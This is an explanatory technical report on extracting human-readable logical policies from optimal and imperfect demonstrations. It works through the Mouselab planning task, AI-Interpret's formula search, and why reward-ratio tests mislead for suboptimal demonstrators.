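# Extracting logical policies from imperfect demonstrations, and why reward ratios mislead

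## Policies, demonstrations and logical formulas

Policy extraction turns a record of choices into a rule of a line or two that a person can read and that would have led to much the same choices. The record shows what the chooser knew and did at each step, and the chooser may be a trained computer program or a volunteer in a psychology experiment. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to make the behaviour of AI systems understandable, developed such methods mainly for programs that already act optimally or close to it. Extraction is harder when the chooser is a mediocre planner, because an accurate rule has to reproduce the mediocre choices, and a method that looks for rules with high rewards can easily return one that performs better than the planner did.

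This report refers throughout to three methods that share a few definitions. Logical Program Policies (Silver, Allen and colleagues, 2020) searches for logical formulas that fit recorded choices. *Automatic discovery of interpretable planning strategies* (Skirzyński, Becker and Lieder, 2021) introduced AI-Interpret, which builds on that method to explain the policies of optimal programs. *Automatic Discovery and Description of Human Planning Strategies* (Skirzyński, Jain and Lieder, 2021) introduced Human-Interpret, which adapts AI-Interpret to records of human planning.

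### The basic definitions

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of a series of decisions. It has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T, a reward function R and a discount factor γ. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. The discount factor makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones.

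A policy, written π, specifies how to act in every state of such a process. The simplest kind assigns one action to each state. More generally, a policy assigns probabilities to the actions in each state, and π(a | s) is the probability of taking action a in state s. The demonstrator is the person or program whose recorded choices are to be described.

One run through the process from start to finish is an episode. The expected reward of a policy, J(π), is the average total reward it earns per episode:

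J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

In the planning task below, γ equals 1, so J(π) is a plain average of episode scores. An optimal policy has the highest possible expected reward, denoted J*.

A demonstration is a recorded pair (s, a), where s is a state and a is the action the demonstrator took in it. Imitation learning is the problem of finding a policy that mimics a set of such pairs. This definition does not involve reward, so how well a policy imitates a demonstrator, good or poor, is a separate question from how much reward either receives.

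### The planning task

The worked numbers all come from one small version of the Mouselab-MDP paradigm, which Callaway, Lieder, Krueger and Griffiths introduced in 2017 to make planning visible. Participants see a map on which every location hides a gain or a loss. To see a location's value, they must click on it and pay a fee, so their clicks show what they considered and in which order.

In the version with increasing variance, the map is a tree with three branches. Each branch has a near node, then a middle node, then a fork to two leaves. That makes 12 nodes and six possible paths, and every path runs through one near node, one middle node and one leaf. The computer fills in fresh rewards for each episode, independently and with equal chances:

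| Node | How many | Possible rewards | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 3 | −4, −2, 2, 4 | 3.2 |
| Middle | 3 | −8, −4, 4, 8 | 6.3 |
| Leaf | 6 | −48, −24, 24, 48 | 37.9 |

Every kind of node is worth zero on average, but the leaves vary about twelve times as much as the near nodes. *A computational process-tracing method for measuring people's planning strategies* (Jain, Callaway and colleagues, 2022) describes this as a common feature of real planning problems, where distant outcomes matter more than immediate ones.

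Each inspection costs 1 and reveals a reward without collecting it; participants collect only the rewards on the path they finally take. They may inspect as many nodes as they like, or none, but they cannot inspect any more once they start to move, as *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) points out. The score is the sum of the three rewards on the path minus the inspection fees. *Experience-driven discovery of planning strategies* (2024), which uses the same kind of task, calls the strategy with the highest score "resource-rational" because the score weighs the quality of a decision against the cost of reaching it.

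The calculations below assume that after the inspections the chooser makes the sensible choice and takes the path with the highest expected sum, counting every uninspected node as zero. Suppose the chooser has found a 24 on one leaf and a −8 on the middle node leading to it. That path has an expected sum of 16 and an untouched path has 0, so the chooser takes the first. If the middle node and leaf had summed to −32, the chooser would have taken a different path.

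With the choice of path settled, the only remaining decisions are what to inspect and when to stop. These decisions form a metalevel MDP, a Markov decision process whose states are states of knowledge and whose actions are steps of thinking. In the planning task, it has the following parts.

- A state is a list of the 12 nodes with the reward of each inspected node filled in and the others blank.
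- An action is an inspection of one node, or the decision to stop.
- Inspecting a blank leaf leads to one of four new states, each with probability 1/4, according to whether the leaf turns out to hold −48, −24, 24 or 48.
- Each inspection earns −1. Stopping earns the expected sum of the best path, given what the chooser knows at that moment.

Scoring an episode by the expected sum at the moment of stopping, rather than by the actual values of the nodes along the path, leaves the average unchanged and removes much of the luck from individual scores. Skirzyński, Becker and Lieder scored their human participants this way for the same reason.

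The tree is small, but it has many possible states. Skirzyński, Becker and Lieder put the number at 4¹², or over 16 million, which is the number of possible combinations of the 12 rewards. If "not yet inspected" counts as a fifth possibility for each node, there are 5¹², or about 244 million, distinct states of knowledge. A policy written as a table with one line per state would therefore be useless to a reader.

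### From predicates to a formula

A predicate is a yes-or-no test on a state and an action, such as "this node has not been inspected" or "this node is a leaf". Some predicates depend only on the state, such as "no 48 has turned up so far", which has the same answer whichever node is being considered for inspection. Someone has to write the vocabulary of predicates for each task, and descriptions can express only what that vocabulary allows. For the planning task, Skirzyński, Becker and Lieder wrote a small grammar that combines a few dozen basic tests into 14,206 predicates.

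A formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF) is an OR of ANDs of predicates:

f(s, a) = (p₁ AND p₂ AND …) OR (q₁ AND q₂ AND …) OR …

For a given state and action, the formula is true or false, so it marks each action as allowed or not allowed. The form suits human readers because it is equivalent to a decision tree. Each AND-clause corresponds to one path through the tree that ends in "yes", and a flowchart can present the predicates as questions.

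The example that will serve most often has a single clause:

*not inspected AND is a leaf AND no 48 seen yet*

Skirzyński, Jain and Lieder use it to illustrate how their method works. As it stands it is only a test, and it does not yet determine what anyone would do. It becomes a policy through a simple convention that goes back to Logical Program Policies: among the actions the formula allows, choose at random with equal chances. In symbols,

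π_f(a | s) = 1 / (number of actions f allows in s), if f allows a, and 0 otherwise.

When the formula allows no inspection, the fraction is undefined, so by a second convention the chooser stops inspecting and takes a path. The result is the formula's policy.

At the start of an episode, all six leaves pass the three tests and no other node does, so the policy inspects each leaf with probability 1/6. Suppose the first leaf inspected holds −24. It now fails the test "not inspected", so each of the five remaining leaves has probability 1/5. If the next leaf holds 48, the test "no 48 seen yet" fails for every node, so the formula allows no more inspections and the chooser stops. The best path leads to the 48 and has an expected sum of 48, because its near and middle nodes are still unknown and add 0 in expectation. Subtracting 2 for the two inspections gives a score of 46.

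If a person had played the same episode, it would yield three demonstrations: inspect some leaf when nothing is known, inspect another leaf after finding −24 at the first, and stop after finding −24 and 48 at the two leaves. Many other formulas agree with these demonstrations. For example, "Not inspected AND no 48 seen yet" also allows both inspections. Only with more data could we tell whether the person was avoiding the near and middle nodes or just hadn't inspected them yet.

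Formulas with an OR can describe behaviour that changes along the way. Skirzyński, Jain and Lieder give this example, here with the predicates in plain words:

*(not inspected AND is a near node AND not all near nodes inspected) OR (not inspected AND all near nodes inspected)*

While any near node is blank, only the left-hand clause can be true, so the policy inspects the three near nodes in random order. After that, the right-hand clause allows any blank node. How many nodes the policy inspects, and how much it earns, depends on the convention for stopping. If the chooser stops when the formula allows no inspection, and only then, the policy inspects all 12 nodes every time. Skirzyński, Jain and Lieder, however, treat stopping as an action to which the predicates can apply, and they translate the right-hand clause into English as an instruction to terminate, or to click on some random nodes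 and then terminate. The figures below use the first convention.

The opposite extreme is the formula that is false for every state and action. It allows nothing, so its policy stops at once and takes a path blindly. Human-Interpret outputs this formula as the instruction "Do not click."

### What different ways of planning earn

The rewards have only a few possible values, so researchers can work out the expected reward of a simple policy by hand. For complicated policies, they simulate many episodes, called rollouts, and average the rewards.

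Take a chooser who inspects one leaf and then stops. Half the time the leaf is negative, and the chooser takes a path that avoids it, with an expected sum of 0. A quarter of the time it holds 24 and a quarter of the time 48, and the chooser goes there. The expected sum of the path is

¼ × 24 + ¼ × 48 = 18,

and after the fee of 1 the expected reward is 17. A single click is thus worth a great deal in this task, provided it goes to a leaf. A single click on a near node brings in only ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 4 = 1.5 before the fee, or 0.5 after it.

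The leaf formula from above takes a little more work. It is easiest to calculate the value of the path and the fees separately.

For the path, notice that stopping at the first 48 loses nothing as far as the leaves are concerned, since no leaf can beat 48. The policy ends up with as good a leaf as it would have found by inspecting all six. The chance that none of six leaves holds a 48 is (3/4)⁶ = 0.178, so the best leaf is a 48 with probability 0.822. The best leaf is a 24 if there is no 48 but not all six are negative, which has probability (3/4)⁶ − (1/2)⁶ = 0.162. In the remaining cases every leaf is negative and the chooser, having inspected them all, has no unknown leaf to escape to. The best is then −24 with probability 0.0154 and −48 with probability 0.0002. Together, with unrounded probabilities,

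48 × 0.822 + 24 × 0.162 − 24 × 0.0154 − 48 × 0.0002 = 42.97.

For the fees, the policy always makes a first inspection. It makes a second only if the first leaf was not a 48, which has probability 3/4, a third only if the first two were not, and so on:

1 + 3/4 + (3/4)² + (3/4)³ + (3/4)⁴ + (3/4)⁵ = 3.29.

The expected reward is 42.97 − 3.29 = 39.68. A chooser who always inspects all six leaves finds equally good paths, but loses 6 for the inspections, which leaves an expected reward of 36.97.

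The same method gives the other rows of the table.

| Way of planning | Expected sum of path | Expected fees | Expected reward, J |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inspection | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One leaf | 18 | 1 | 17 |
| Two leaves | 28.5 | 2 | 26.5 |
| All six leaves | 42.97 | 6 | 36.97 |
| Leaves until a 48 appears | 42.97 | 3.29 | 39.68 |
| Three near nodes | 2.625 | 3 | −0.375 |
| Three near and three middle nodes | 6.094 | 6 | 0.094 |
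| Optimal policy | – | – | 39.97 |

Only the last figure is published. Skirzyński, Becker and Lieder computed it by dynamic programming, an exact method that works backwards from the final decisions. The other figures are hand calculations from the reward sets and the fee.

The leaf formula is within 0.29 points of the optimum, and nearly all of that difference comes from ties. In the 18 per cent of episodes without a 48, two or three branches often have equally good leaves. When two branches tie, the leaf formula never inspects the middle node of either, although inspecting one would improve the path by 3 points on average for a deduction of 1.

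Skirzyński, Becker and Lieder report 39.17 points per episode for the flowchart that AI-Interpret produced for this task. This seems inconsistent with the result for the leaf formula, because they describe the flowchart in almost the same terms: inspect leaves until a 48 appears, then stop. In episodes without a 48, the flowchart probably goes on to inspect all six near and middle nodes. A rule that does this earns 39.17 by the arithmetic above. The extra inspections deduct 6 points and provide information worth about 3.

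Inspecting the wrong nodes reduces the reward far more than this. Inspecting all three near nodes in every episode earns slightly less than inspecting nothing, because the third near node improves the path by only 0.25 and costs 1. Inspecting the middle nodes as well brings the result back to just above zero. Inspecting all 12 nodes earns about 33.35, which is less than inspecting only the leaves.

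People use strategies from both ends of this table. In the experiment that Jain and colleagues analysed, participants searched the leaves for the best possible outcome on 36.6 per cent of trials. They did not plan at all on 13.2 per cent, and used strategies limited to the near nodes on a further 6.5 per cent. They also rarely carried out any strategy perfectly. Even those searching the leaves sometimes clicked elsewhere or stopped early. In their own experiment, Skirzyński, Becker and Lieder recorded a median expected score of 33.25 among 78 participants who planned without help. That is 83 per cent of the optimum, but the researchers had excluded everyone who never clicked, and the mean was only 28.41. Another 79 participants, who could see the flowchart as they planned, reached a median of 36.80.

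## How the formula search works when the demonstrator is optimal

We found the leaf formula by thinking about the task, but a search method has to find such a formula from recorded choices alone. It starts with thousands of predicates, which can combine in too many ways to check each one. Silver, Allen and colleagues (2020), in *Few-Shot Bayesian Imitation Learning with Logical Program Policies*, made the search practical by listing predicates one at a time, simplest first, and using a standard decision-tree learning algorithm to combine them. They assumed that the demonstrator is optimal. AI-Interpret keeps the search and the assumption, and adds a limit on the formula's length and a test of its reward.

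### Scoring a formula

Silver and colleagues treat imitation as a problem of Bayesian inference. Each formula has a prior probability, assigned before looking at any data, and a likelihood, which is the probability that the formula's policy would have produced the recorded actions. Their product is proportional to the posterior probability, which measures how credible the formula is once the data are in. Writing D for the set of demonstrations,

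p(π | D) ∝ p(π) × p(D | π).

The prior gives higher probability to formulas with fewer and simpler predicates. It comes from a probabilistic grammar, a set of rules for building predicates in which every rule has a probability. A predicate's probability is the product of the probabilities of the rules used to build it. The method was first tested on grid games, where an action is a click on a cell. In a game with four kinds of cell, building the predicate "the clicked cell is empty" takes three rules with probability 1/2 each and a choice of cell kind with probability 1/4, so the predicate's probability is 1/32, or about 0.031. "The cell to the right of the clicked cell is empty" also requires a direction and a distance, which lowers its probability to 0.0039. A formula's prior is proportional to the product of its predicates' probabilities, so every additional predicate makes the formula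 less probable.

The likelihood is the product of π_f(a | s) over all the demonstrations. In the earlier episode, the person inspected a leaf, found −24, inspected another, found 48 and stopped. The leaf formula allows six nodes at the first step, five at the second and then only stopping, so its likelihood is 1/6 × 1/5 × 1 = 1/30. The broader formula "not inspected AND no 48 seen yet" allows twelve nodes and then eleven, so its likelihood is 1/132. The leaf formula's likelihood is 4.4 times as high because both formulas allow everything the person did, but the leaf formula allows fewer alternatives.

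The prior, however, favors the broader formula, because the leaf formula has one more predicate, "is a leaf". If the grammar gives that predicate a probability of 1/100, the broader formula is still more probable after one episode. After four similar episodes, the leaf formula's likelihood is about 375 times higher, which makes it the more probable of the two.

The likelihood of a record is the product of its actions' probabilities, so if the formula forbids a single demonstrated action, the whole record has probability zero, even if hundreds of other actions fit. This can happen even with an optimal demonstrator. When two branches of the planning task tie, the optimal policy may inspect a middle node to choose between them, and one such click reduces the leaf formula's likelihood to zero. Silver and colleagues had the same problem when they made each action in some of their demonstrations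 random with probability 0.2. The search found no formula consistent with those records within its budget. They fixed this by including a small error rate in the likelihood.

### From recorded actions to a formula

Silver and colleagues estimate that searching through whole formulas would mean checking more than 13.5 billion of them for one of the simplest games, so they turn the search into a classification problem. Each demonstration (s, a) becomes a positive example, a pair that the formula should allow. Every other action available in the same state becomes a negative example. Evaluating the predicates on each pair then gives a row of true-or-false values.

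Here are some of the rows for the episode above, with three predicates:

| What the person knows | Node considered | Not inspected | Is a leaf | No 48 seen yet | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One leaf holds −24 | The leaf inspected next | Yes | Yes | Yes | Positive |
| One leaf holds −24 | A near node | Yes | No | Yes | Negative |
| One leaf holds −24 | The leaf holding −24 | No | Yes | Yes | Negative |
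| One leaf holds −24 | Another blank leaf | Yes | Yes | Yes | Negative |
| Two leaves hold −24 and 48 | A blank leaf | Yes | Yes | No | Negative |

A decision-tree learner picks the predicate that best separates the positive rows from the negative ones, splits the rows by their answers, and repeats this within each part. It is greedy, meaning it takes the best split at each step without planning ahead. Without the fourth row, the learner builds a tree in which only a path of three yeses ends in "allow", and that path is the leaf formula.

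Larger trees can have several paths that end in "allow". Each path becomes one AND-clause of the formula, with a NOT in front of every predicate where the path takes the "no" branch.

The fourth row causes trouble because it has the same answers as the first but the opposite label. The other blank leaf was just as good a choice, but the person could only click one of them. Silver and colleagues accept such false negatives because they expect them to usually be a small fraction of the negative examples. That is plausible on a large grid where most clicks are mistakes, but it is not true of the planning task. When the demonstrator picks a leaf at the start of an episode, five of the twelve remaining actions are leaves that are exactly as good.

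AI-Interpret avoids the problem by using as negative examples only actions that are worse than the best one according to the demonstrator's policy. At the start of an episode, the negative examples are therefore the six near and middle nodes and the decision to stop. AI-Interpret can do this because it has access to the demonstrator's whole policy, as well as a record of what the demonstrator did.

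The search runs in rounds, starting with only the most probable predicate and adding the next most probable one each round. In each round, the method runs the tree learner five times with different random seeds, reads a formula off each tree, and scores each formula by multiplying its prior by its likelihood. It keeps the 25 best-scoring policies found so far. The search can stop when the next predicate's own probability is lower than all 25 scores, because any formula containing that predicate would score lower still. Otherwise, it stops after a fixed number of rounds.

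The 25 policies approximate the posterior distribution, each weighted by its share of the total score. To choose an action, Logical Program Policies averages their action probabilities using these weights and takes the action with the highest average. A blend of 25 formulas is not useful as a description, so AI-Interpret takes only the formula with the highest posterior probability.

### How well the search works on games

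Silver and colleagues tested the method on six games that share one grammar of predicates. In Nim, two players take turns removing matchsticks from two columns, and the player who removes the last matchstick wins. The winning strategy is to level the columns at every turn. The opponent in these tests plays perfectly, so a single wrong click loses the game. Other games involve trapping a rabbit, building stairs up to a star, or fencing in a sheep. Each game had 11 demonstrations for training and 9 new layouts for testing, often of a different size.

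For every game, some set of five or fewer demonstrations was enough for the method to win on all the test layouts. A standard convolutional network needed 1,000 demonstrations to win consistently at Nim and 5,000 at a chess puzzle called Checkmate Tactic. A fully convolutional network, whose structure suits grids better, needed 100 for Nim and 500 for the puzzle.

Much of the search's speed comes from splitting it in two. The method found a winning policy for Nim after listing fewer than 100 predicates, in about a second on a laptop, and needed fewer than 10,000 for each of the other games. A rival method that searched whole formulas one by one won about 45 per cent of the Nim tests and none in any other game. After six hours, it still had not found a policy that always won at Nim.

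The preference for simple predicates also helped in two of the six games. When the researchers replaced the grammar's prior with a uniform one, the success rate fell to 44 per cent in Checkmate Tactic and 78 per cent in the rabbit game, but stayed at 100 per cent in the other four. The logical form mattered more, since a neural network that received the first 10,000 predicates as inputs won no tests in two of the games.

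All of these figures measure wins. Silver and colleagues did not measure how often the learned policy chose the same click as the demonstrator. They explain in their problem statement that they assume the demonstrator is optimal, so reaching the goal is a fair test of whether the policy has learned what the demonstrator does.

With all 11 demonstrations, the best formula for the fencing game used 9 predicates and the best one for the rabbit game used 97. A program can easily follow a formula with 97 predicates, but a person would learn little from reading it. Some of the predicates were redundant. The researchers attribute this to the greedy tree learner and suggest pruning as a remedy.

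### What AI-Interpret adds

Skirzyński, Becker and Lieder wanted formulas that people could use, and they were willing to leave some of the demonstrator's behaviour unexplained to get them. They define the problem as follows. Among the formulas whose AND-clauses contain at most d predicates, and whose policies satisfy

J(π_f) / J(π) ≥ α,

find the one that reproduces the largest number of demonstrations. The fraction on the left is the reward ratio, the formula's expected reward divided by that of the interpreted policy, π. The threshold α is the aspiration value. In their experiments π is the optimal policy itself.

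The algorithm starts with all the demonstrations and drops groups of them only when it has to. It follows these steps.

1. It evaluates every predicate on every demonstration, which turns each demonstration into a long vector of zeros and ones.
2. It sorts the vectors into N clusters by hierarchical clustering. Each vector begins as a cluster of its own, and the algorithm repeatedly merges the two clusters with the smallest average distance between their members. The distance between two demonstrations is the number of predicates on which they differ.
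3. It gives each cluster a value. This is the posterior score of the best formula that Logical Program Policies can find for that cluster alone, multiplied by the cluster's share of all the demonstrations. A large cluster with a simple description gets a high value.
4. It ignores clusters that are too small to be representative.
5. It randomly divides each remaining cluster into a part for finding formulas and a part for calculating their likelihood.
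6. It runs Logical Program Policies on the combined clusters, first allowing one predicate per AND-clause, then two, and so on up to d.
7. It simulates many episodes with each resulting formula to estimate its reward ratio, and discards any formula whose ratio is more than δ below the best one.
8. From the formulas that are left, it chooses the one with the fewest predicates.
9. If the reward ratio of this formula is at least α, the algorithm returns it and stops.
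10. If not, or if step 6 found no formula, it removes the cluster with the lowest value and returns to step 5. When no clusters remain, it concludes that the vocabulary of predicates is inadequate.

Removing clusters lets the search get past the zero likelihoods. If the clicks that settle ties between branches have similar predicate vectors, they will tend to fall in the same cluster. That cluster is small and hard to describe, so the search is likely to remove it early. A short formula about leaves can then fit everything that remains.

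The two thresholds do different jobs. The tolerance δ in step 7 sets how much reward the user would give up for a simpler formula. (It is separate from the tolerance τ on reward divergence, which belongs to the replacement for the ratio test.) To see its effect, suppose that the search has produced four candidates for the planning task, and leave aside how well each fits the demonstrations:

| Formula | Predicates | Expected reward | Reward ratio |
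|---|---|---|---|
| Not inspected | 1 | 33.35 | 0.834 |
| Not inspected AND is a leaf | 2 | 36.97 | 0.925 |
| Not inspected AND is a leaf AND no 48 seen yet | 3 | 39.68 | 0.993 |
| A longer formula that also settles ties optimally | 5 or more | 39.97 | 1 |

With δ = 0.025, only the last two formulas pass step 7, and step 8 chooses the one with three predicates. With δ = 0.1, the formula with two predicates would also pass, and step 8 would choose it instead, reducing the score by about 3 points per episode.

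The algorithm uses the aspiration value α to decide whether to accept the chosen formula or keep removing demonstrations. All four candidates would pass at α = 0.7, even the rule that inspects every node on the map, which is nothing like the optimal policy. The ratio test alone therefore does not check whether a formula fits the demonstrator's choices. The likelihood does, but only for the demonstrations still in the data. For the removed ones, the only check is the ratio, which limits how much reward the formula can lose by ignoring them.

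Skirzyński, Becker and Lieder give two different thresholds. Their problem statement uses α, but their explanation of the parameters uses α − δ. The lower figure makes some sense, because step 8 can choose a formula up to δ worse than the best. If the best formula only just reaches α, a threshold of α would make the algorithm reject the simpler formula chosen in step 8 and delete more data, even though it had already found an acceptable formula.

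### Settings and results

The researchers applied AI-Interpret to three versions of the planning task. In addition to the version with increasing variance, there is one with decreasing variance, which swaps the rewards of the near nodes and the leaves, and one with constant variance, where every node holds −10, −5, 5 or 10. They ran the optimal policy for each version to produce the demonstrations. The main settings were these:

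| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations per version | 64 |
| Predicates in the vocabulary | 14,206 |
| Aspiration value, α | 0.7 |
| Tolerance, δ | 0.025 |
| Maximum predicates per AND-clause, d | 5 |
| Rollouts per formula | 100,000 |
| Clusters, N | 18 (23 for decreasing variance) |
| Smallest cluster kept | 2.5% of demonstrations |

To choose N, they calculated the total value of the clusters for a range of values of N and looked for the points where adding one more cluster increased the total most. This gave four candidates for N, and so up to four formulas for each version of the task. They kept the formula whose decision tree had the fewest nodes and translated its predicates by hand into flowchart questions.

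| Variance | Flowchart's reward | Optimal reward | Reward ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing | 39.17 | 39.97 | 0.98 |
| Decreasing | 28.47 | 30.14 | 0.94 |
| Constant | 7.03 | 9.33 | 0.75 |

The simplest flowchart, the one for decreasing variance, is to inspect the three near nodes and then move. The best of the three is worth 31.5 on average, and subtracting 3 for the inspections gives an expected reward of 28.5, very close to the published figure.

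For increasing variance, the wording of the predicates supports the earlier guess about the 39.17, that the chooser inspects the whole map when no leaf holds a 48. Two of the researchers' translated predicates are "Is it on the highest level among unobserved nodes?" and "Was the previously observed value a 48?" A rule made from these two questions starts with the leaves. If none of the six holds a 48, the middle nodes become the highest unobserved level, so the rule moves on to them and then to the near nodes.

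With constant variance, a short rule loses much more reward. The flowchart directs people to near and middle nodes on the most promising path until they find a 10, then to the two leaves beyond it, and sometimes back again. It still earns only three quarters of the optimal reward. AI-Interpret could return it because the aspiration value α was 0.7. If α had been 0.8, the algorithm would have had to reject it and keep searching.

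The researchers also ran ablation studies, which test a method with one of its parts removed, and concluded that AI-Interpret was critical to finding interpretable rules. They explain that Logical Program Policies alone can fail to find any formula because the demonstrations may include rare behaviour that the predicates cannot express, or because a formula that fits the part of the data used to find it may forbid an action in the part used to calculate its likelihood.

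In experiments on all three versions, people who could see the flowchart planned significantly better than people who could not. In the version with increasing variance, the median share of clicks that agreed with the flowchart was 74.1 per cent for those who could see it and 46.6 per cent for those who could not. In a fourth experiment, flowcharts improved people's decisions more than training with performance feedback did.

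### Why the reward ratio is a sound test here

No policy can earn more than the optimal reward, J*, and that includes the formula's policy. If the interpreted policy is optimal, then J(π) = J* and, as long as J* is positive, the reward ratio cannot exceed 1. The reward that the formula loses is

J* − J(π_f) = (1 − reward ratio) × J*,

and for any accepted formula this is at most (1 − α) × J*. In the planning task with α = 0.7, an accepted formula earns at least 27.98 points per episode and falls short of the demonstrator by at most 11.99. Raising α to 0.95 would reduce the largest possible shortfall to 2.00.

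Estimates from rollouts can exceed 1, but with 100,000 episodes the excess is tiny. For the leaf formula, the standard error of the average score is about 0.04 points, or 0.1% of the optimal reward.

A high ratio is meaningful because there is an upper limit on reward. When the demonstrator is optimal, no policy can earn a higher reward, so a formula can increase its ratio only by bringing its reward closer to the demonstrator's. This limit disappears when the demonstrator is a person who plans badly, because a formula can then pass the test through better planning.

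## Choosing what to extract from imperfect demonstrations, and preparing them

A formula that accurately describes an optimal demonstrator also describes a good policy, so researchers using AI-Interpret didn't have to choose between describing the demonstrator and finding a good policy. When the demonstrator is imperfect, they have to choose whether to describe what the demonstrator does, do better, or find out what task the demonstrator was attempting.

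A participant in the planning task might always inspect only the three near nodes and then take the most promising path. The table gives a good result for each aim for this participant.

| Aim | Result for this participant | Success means that |
|---|---|---|
| Describe | "Not inspected AND is a near node" | the formula gives high probabilities to the participant's choices in new episodes, including the poor ones |
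| Do better | "Not inspected AND is a leaf AND no 48 seen yet" | the new policy earns more than the participant, or at least achieves results the participant would accept |
| Recover the task | "End on a leaf with as many points as possible after fees" | anyone who solves the inferred task, perhaps on another map, achieves what the participant was trying to achieve |

The second formula earns about 40 points more per episode than the first, but a researcher would learn nothing about the participant from it. The third aim hardly matters in a laboratory experiment, because the experimenters set the task and explained it to everyone. It matters in robotics, where people often find it easier to show a robot how to do a job than to write down the rules.

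### Slips and poor strategies

People lose points both by following a good strategy carelessly and by following a poor strategy carefully. Suppose that one participant uses the leaf formula but has a probability q of giving up before each click. Let V(k) be the expected reward still to come after k leaves without a 48. Then

V(k) = q × A(k) + (1 − q) × (−1 + ¼ × 48 + ¾ × V(k + 1)),

where A(k) = 24 × (1 − (2/3)ᵏ) is the expected sum of the best path if the participant gives up at that point. After all six leaves, V(6) is 19.75. Working backwards from there with q = 0.1 gives V(0) = 31.81, so the lapses cost this participant almost 8 points per episode. A second participant never lapses but inspects all 12 nodes every time, which earns 33.35.

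The two participants' rewards are close, but their records look quite different. The first participant's early stops happen at random, so no predicate can separate the states where they occur from those where they don't. The second participant's unnecessary clicks recur in every episode, so the pattern becomes clearer with more episodes. A description of the behavior should leave out the random stops or allow for them with an error rate, but it has to include the unnecessary clicks. Someone trying to outperform the demonstrator will want to remove both.

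Whether a departure looks random also depends on the vocabulary of predicates. In about 6 per cent of the trials that Jain and colleagues analysed, participants searched the leaves but stopped once they had found the second-highest reward twice in a row. Skirzyński, Jain and Lieder could not recover this rule automatically because their vocabulary had no predicate for the second-highest reward, and without one these stops look like a loss of patience.

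### Doing better than the demonstrator

Most imitation methods treat demonstrations as nearly optimal. Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*, make the weaker assumption that each demonstration was good enough for the person who gave it. They take the idea from the theory of satisficing, which Herbert Simon proposed in 1956. It holds that people who face hard decisions settle for an acceptable option and do not search for the best one. A novice who lands a simulated spacecraft without crashing may be content with a slow and jerky landing. The quality at which a person is content is that person's aspiration level. (AI-Interpret's aspiration value, α, is something else, a threshold on the reward ratio.)

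The method never estimates these levels. It measures each attempt on several cost features, such as the distance from the landing pad, for which lower is always better. Then it trains a policy to beat the demonstrations on every feature by a margin. The amount by which an attempt fails to do so is its subdominance:

Σₖ max(0, 1 + βₖ × (fₖ(attempt) − fₖ(demonstration))).

Here fₖ is the k-th cost feature, and its term reaches zero only when the policy's attempt is better than the demonstration on that feature by at least 1/βₖ. Suppose a demonstrator landed 0.5 units from the centre of the pad while rotating at 0.2, and the policy's attempt lands 0.2 units away while rotating at 0.3. With β = 5 for both features, the required margin is 0.2. The distance term is 1 + 5 × (−0.3) = −0.5, which counts as zero. The rotation term is 1 + 5 × 0.1 = 1.5, so further training will concentrate on rotation.

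If every term is zero, the attempt is at least as good as the demonstration on every feature. Suppose the demonstrator judges landings by a weighted sum of the features, with no negative weights. Then an attempt with zero subdominance must be acceptable, whatever the weights and the threshold for acceptability are. Shah and colleagues prove this, which is why they can leave the aspiration levels unknown.

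"Focused" refers to how poor demonstrations lose their influence. A demonstration that the policy already beats by the full margin contributes nothing to the training signal. As the policy improves, more demonstrations drop out, and the best ones have most of the influence on training. The number that remain also gives a guarantee under certain mathematical conditions. If 10 out of 100 demonstrations still contribute when training has found the best policy, the policy should on average satisfy at least 90 per cent of new demonstrations from the same source.

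A policy acceptable in this sense need not have the highest reward. In the planning task, two natural features are the fees and the value of the path. The participant who inspects the three near nodes pays 3 and finds a path worth 2.625 on average. Inspecting two leaves is better on both features, with a fee of 2 and a path worth 28.5. The leaf formula earns 13 points more than inspecting two leaves, but its fees are 3.29, so a participant who cared only about fees could object to it.

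Shah and colleagues tested several versions of their method on five simulated control problems, using 100 demonstrations per problem from a mediocre program. The main version, which trains in the simulator as it learns, beat the demonstrations' average score on all five. On the landing problem, it scored 268 against the demonstrations' average of 113. But on a one-legged hopping robot it scored 1,470, while another method, which first estimates a reward function from ranked demonstrations, scored 2,657.

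Demonstrations from people were much harder to learn from. Human players of the landing game averaged 173 points, with scores from −419 to 303. The main version reached 193, an improvement that is small next to the spread of the players' scores, but none of the nine other methods tested, including the four other versions of the same approach, got above 6.

This training produces a neural network. One could then run a formula search on the network, and the formula would describe a better pilot than the people in the data.

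### Recovering the task

A robot arm that copies a person's movements will fail as soon as someone moves the cup. In *Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, Chou, Ozay and Berenson instead infer the rules of the task, so that a planner can work out movements that obey them. They write the rules in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. For example, a robot making coffee might have to stay away from the coffee machine until it has picked up the mug, then eventually reach the machine. A temporal formula is true or false of a whole episode, whereas AI-Interpret's formulas determine whether one action is allowed in one state.

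Successful demonstrations alone can't identify the rules, because any successful path satisfies many formulas, including the one that permits everything. Most earlier methods ruled out the wrong formulas with examples of failure, but demonstrating a failure such as a crash can be unsafe. Chou and colleagues instead assume that the demonstrator obeys the rules and otherwise tries, perhaps imperfectly, to keep some quantity low, such as the length of the path. If the demonstrator made a detour, then, the rules probably required it.

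The method applies this reasoning in two ways. To locate the regions that the rules mention, it uses the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, equations that a solution to a constrained problem normally satisfies if no small change can lower the cost without breaking a constraint. For example, a path might bend away from the straight line, touch the edge of a box and then head for the goal. Without the box, straightening the path a little would shorten it, so the conditions would fail. They hold if the rules require a visit to the box and its edge lies exactly where the path turns. The method solves for the edge positions that make the conditions hold. When the demonstrations are imperfect and no positions work exactly, it chooses the ones that come closest.

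To find the logical structure, it searches for counterexamples:

1. Propose a short formula that all the demonstrations satisfy.
2. Ask a planner for a path that also satisfies the formula but costs less than the demonstrator's cost divided by 1 + δ, where δ is the largest fraction by which the demonstrator may exceed the lowest possible cost.
3. If the planner finds one, reject the formula, record the cheap path as an example that the true rules must forbid, and return to step 1.
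4. If the planner finds none, accept the formula. If step 1 has run out of formulas of the current length, allow a longer one.

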